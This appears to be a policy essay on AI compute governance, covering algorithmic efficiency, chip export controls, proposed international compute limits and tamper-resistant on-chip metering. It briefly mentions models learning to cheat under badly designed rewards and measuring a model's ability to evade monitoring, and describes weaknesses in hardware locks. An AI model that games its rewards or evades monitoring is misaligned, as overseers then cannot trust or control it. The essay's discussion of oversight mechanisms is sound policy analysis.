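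Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended lowering that threshold to 10^25. The company thinks it trains more efficiently than its competitors and expects the change to cover more of its own models, as co-founder Sam McCandlish explains in IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*. But if efficiency improves sixfold a year, a tenfold cut offsets only about 15 months of progress.

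The word "most" allows exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, argues that Anthropic's largest models probably used more than 10^26 operations. If training Claude Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations and newer methods are three times as efficient, training an equivalent model would still take 10^26. Both numbers are guesses, but a threshold can miss many good models and still catch the most dangerous ones, at least for a while.

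### Why efficiency does not remove the leaders' advantage

Better algorithms also help the companies with the most compute. If one developer has 16 times as much compute as another and both become six times as efficient, the first still has 16 times as much effective compute. It can use the gain to build a better model instead of building the same one with less compute.

Larger developers may even gain more from a published idea than developers with small clusters. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help little in small training runs and a lot in large ones. In his invented example, a design that activates only part of the model at a time saves 10% at 10^20 operations but makes training four times as efficient at 10^25. The real numbers are unknown, and the pattern may not hold.

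Compute also helps developers find better algorithms. In *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, ChinaTalk sees little reason to expect companies with few chips to innovate faster, since those with more chips can run more experiments. Anthropic's spending fits this view. The company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. At an assumed price of $2 an hour for an H100, a training run of 10^26 operations would cost about $140 million, or 1.4% of that quarter's spending. Most of the rest presumably went on experiments, producing training data and serving customers.

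Anthropic's figures therefore weaken the case for laws that regulate single training runs more than the case for chip controls. A company may no longer need an enormous training run to build a leading model, but it still seems to need an enormous stock of chips to stay in the lead.

This reply is also limited, because it concerns who is ahead, while the danger from a model depends on what it can do. If a capability would let a small group cause great harm, it is little comfort that the largest companies have better models by the time that group obtains it.

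### Three aims for chip controls

Governments could use chip controls to keep a national lead, to slow the spread of dangerous capabilities, or to support an international limit that binds everyone. The present controls suit some of these aims better than others.

| Feature of the controls | National lead | Slower spread | International limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrictions on tools and HBM | Help, by holding down Huawei's output | Help, by limiting the sources of chips | Leave fewer fabs to monitor, but give China a reason to build its own supply |
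| Licences based on the buyer's country | Help | Miss dangerous users in other countries | Place no matching duty on the United States |
| The limit on renting abroad | Helps | Restricts large training runs more than the use of finished models | Creates customer records, but only for one side's companies |
| Officials' freedom to waive controls | Hurts when they trade the lead away | Hurts | Leaves room to bargain, but makes promises less credible |

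Some people support a national lead in AI for the sake of safety. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that democracies can slow down only as much as their lead allows, so a larger lead gives them more time to be careful. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, got no clear answer, and suspects that no lead will ever feel large enough because each sign of Chinese progress brings back the fear of losing.

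ChinaTalk gives another reason to doubt Amodei's argument. Chinese developers make part of their progress by following American ones: they train on American models' outputs, reuse proven methods and buy the same data later at a lower price. If American companies held back new models for six months, Chinese companies would have about six months' less material to learn from, and the gap might barely change. Restricting American companies' compute would shrink the lead, though probably not eliminate it. If that is right, the United States could slow down somewhat without tighter export controls and still keep a lead.

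There is little evidence so far that companies will give up some of their lead for safety. According to 机器之心, Amodei announced on 30 November 2026 that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks. Six weeks is about a fifth of the six-and-a-half-month gap with China, and the delay applies to only one model at one company.

Chip controls can do less to limit the spread of dangerous capabilities, because running a model takes far less hardware than training it. Barnett writes that a developer may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a frontier model but only a few to run it. The weights of the leading open models (the numbers that make up a trained model) take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, chip controls can do little to stop people from using them.

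Even without published weights, the controls only buy time. For a group whose own compute stays constant and who learns new methods at once, the delay is:

delay in years = log(leader's compute ÷ group's compute) ÷ log(yearly efficiency gain)

With a hundredth of the leader's compute, the group would be about 4.2 years behind at a threefold yearly gain, 2.6 years at sixfold and 1.1 years at 60-fold. A delay of two or three years could be valuable if others used it to fix vulnerable software or prepare for biological attacks, but the controls don't make anyone do either.

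An international limit is the hardest aim to reconcile with the present rules, which restrict China's compute but let American companies build as much as they can pay for. China would have little reason to see these rules as a first step toward an agreement that limits both countries.

### The case for keeping the supply chain concentrated

Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that governments could gradually lose the ability to restrain AI development, without noticing, before they decide they need it. He considers it difficult to recover control of chips that have spread widely, and almost impossible to reverse algorithmic progress or the release of a dangerous model. Since nobody knows where the points of no return are, he recommends acting early.

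One of Barnett's recommendations is to keep the chip supply chain concentrated. As long as a few fabs make nearly all advanced chips, inspectors would have few places to watch and could record each new chip as it left the factory. He considers this much easier than finding chips already sold. He therefore supports export controls on chipmaking tools. At a minimum, he wants governments to send such tools only to countries likely to accept inspections later.

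He would also limit direct sales of AI chips to small buyers and have them rent from large cloud companies. The November 2026 rule moves partly in this direction by favouring American cloud companies in Southeast Asia. But the rule also limits renting to Chinese customers, which could lead them to buy smuggled chips or Huawei's instead. Officials would find either harder to track than a rented chip in Malaysia.

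The main difficulty is that controls on tools keep the chip supply chain concentrated today but also give China a reason to build its own. Barnett's policy can still make sense for tools such as lithography machines, where the restrictions probably do more to delay a Chinese supply chain than to encourage one.

An agreement might still be possible if China had a separate supply chain. Inspection depends on the fabs being few and known, and they need not all belong to American allies. If China made its advanced chips in five or ten known fabs, inspectors could watch those as well, provided Beijing let them in. Barnett expects any agreement to start with the United States and China.

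Korean-owned chip plants in China are less of a problem for compute governance than Chinese-owned ones, because US officials can see from their annual licences what equipment they plan to bring in. If a policy drove Samsung out but left its machines behind, the machines would be harder to track.

### What an international limit would involve

Several groups have drafted agreements on governing compute. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button", a set of rules that would let governments halt training runs that exceed a chosen number of operations. It would combine production quotas and export controls with a worldwide chip registry, identity checks on buyers, and chips that cannot exceed a set amount of computation.

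Barnett describes a similar system in more detail. Countries would ban training runs above a threshold, move all large clusters into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory, and let other countries check that they comply. People could keep using existing models, which would reduce the economic cost. For the pause to last more than a few months, governments would also have to restrict research that makes training more efficient. This is probably the least acceptable part of the plan, since it means monitoring researchers as well as machines.

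His precedent for intrusive checks is the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's nuclear sites despite deep distrust. But those inspectors could count missiles, and each missile remained as dangerous as before. A cluster that is harmless under an agreement signed in 2027 could be dangerous two years later, even if no chips were added.

A treaty would therefore need an adjustable threshold. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel lower it whenever a model reaches a given score with less compute than before. The panel would depend on honest figures, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that existing American and European rules on training compute have relied on developers' own reports, with no independent technical way to check them.

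backslashN worries that Anthropic's disclosure undermines such agreements. One proposal, called Plan A, would make algorithmic advances public on the assumption that every cluster large enough to exploit them was under watch. If frontier training takes less compute than its designers thought, more clusters escape notice. Another commentator in the same discussion concludes that secret projects are easier than Plan A assumed, so a pause could not last as long. That seems a fair reading. The disclosure shortens the useful life of a compute agreement but does not make one pointless.

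Some developers want to measure models more directly. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A lower loss usually means a more capable model. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomes the idea but objects that pretraining loss does not reflect the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded for success.

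Model scores support the objection. Three successive Claude Sonnet models had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137, compared with o3's 149. A limit on loss could therefore have stopped the weaker model and allowed the stronger one. Kaplan also expects that such a limit would lead developers to use more reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to cheat.

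Anthropic would combine several measures, including general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Inspectors cannot get any of these from a chip register, so they need access to the company. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to letting independent evaluators work inside. Compute would still help inspectors decide which companies to visit, because any company near the frontier is likely to own or rent many chips.

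### Chips that enforce conditions on their own use

An export licence controls who receives a chip. Engineers have proposed chips that would also restrict how their owners use them. These chips would do much more than check their location, because they would measure the computation they perform and block any beyond a limit.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes how on-chip metering could work. The chip holds an allowance of operations, subtracts each one it performs, and stops at zero until it receives a new signed licence. An allowance of 10^21 operations would last an H100 about a month at 40% of its top speed. A company training a large model would need fresh licences for thousands of chips, which would give the issuer a chance to ask what the run was for.

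There are three main designs, each with a different weakness:

- **Many small locks.** Designers spread about 10,000 security blocks across the chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together they would take up at most 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion transistors, but an attacker can reach them all over the chip's surface.
- **One guard processor.** A separate processor in a tamper-proof enclosure checks everything that enters or leaves the AI chip. It is easier to protect, but a single flaw could defeat it, and nobody has published how much it would slow the chip.
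- **Existing counters.** The H100 already counts its operations. Reusing those counters would be cheapest, but their makers designed them for finding faults, and an owner can reach them through the chip's built-in software.

No working prototype of a full metering system exists. One estimate in the same paper is that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop one, and that it would take another four years for enough chips in use to have the feature. If work began in January 2027, enough chips would have it some time between mid-2032 and early 2035. Efficiency gains will probably slow before then. But if the sixfold rate continued until mid-2032, a single H100 could match one of today's 10^26-operation runs in about five months, and a limit aimed at large clusters would come too late.

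The plan also depends on the same companies as the export controls. Nvidia would have to design the feature into its chips, TSMC would have to make them, and packaging firms would have to fit the enclosure. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) adds supervision by an international body, which would keep a register of fabs, chips and data centres, post staff from rival countries at the factories, and perhaps lock some machines so that they could make only the approved design.

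Inspectors would take apart about one finished device in 1,000. If someone had slipped 1,000 altered chips into the supply, the sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one. For 100 altered chips, the chance falls to about 10%. Such sampling would help against a secret training run, which needs many chips. It would do little to protect a model's weights, since a thief might need to compromise only one device, as Aarne and Petrie acknowledge.

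Older chips would not have these limits, so governments would have to register and monitor them until they went out of use. Huawei's chips would also lack the limits unless China joined. For countries that do not trust each other, Aarne and Petrie suggest putting two guard processors in each device, one from each bloc, which must agree before the chip acts. They think this might raise the added cost from 5% to 10%, though both sides would still have to trust the enclosure around the processors.

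The premise about how governments will use their power matters even more for metered chips. When Washington tightens an export rule, a foreign data centre loses future deliveries but keeps the chips it has. If Washington alone signed the licences for metered chips, it could stop machines that a customer had already bought and installed. Foreign buyers who watched the H20 go from legal to barred to taxable within a few months would have good reason to refuse such chips. Aarne and Petrie consider requiring several parties to approve any change to the rules. This would make the chips easier to accept abroad, but the United States would have to give up the freedom to act alone that it has used throughout the export controls.
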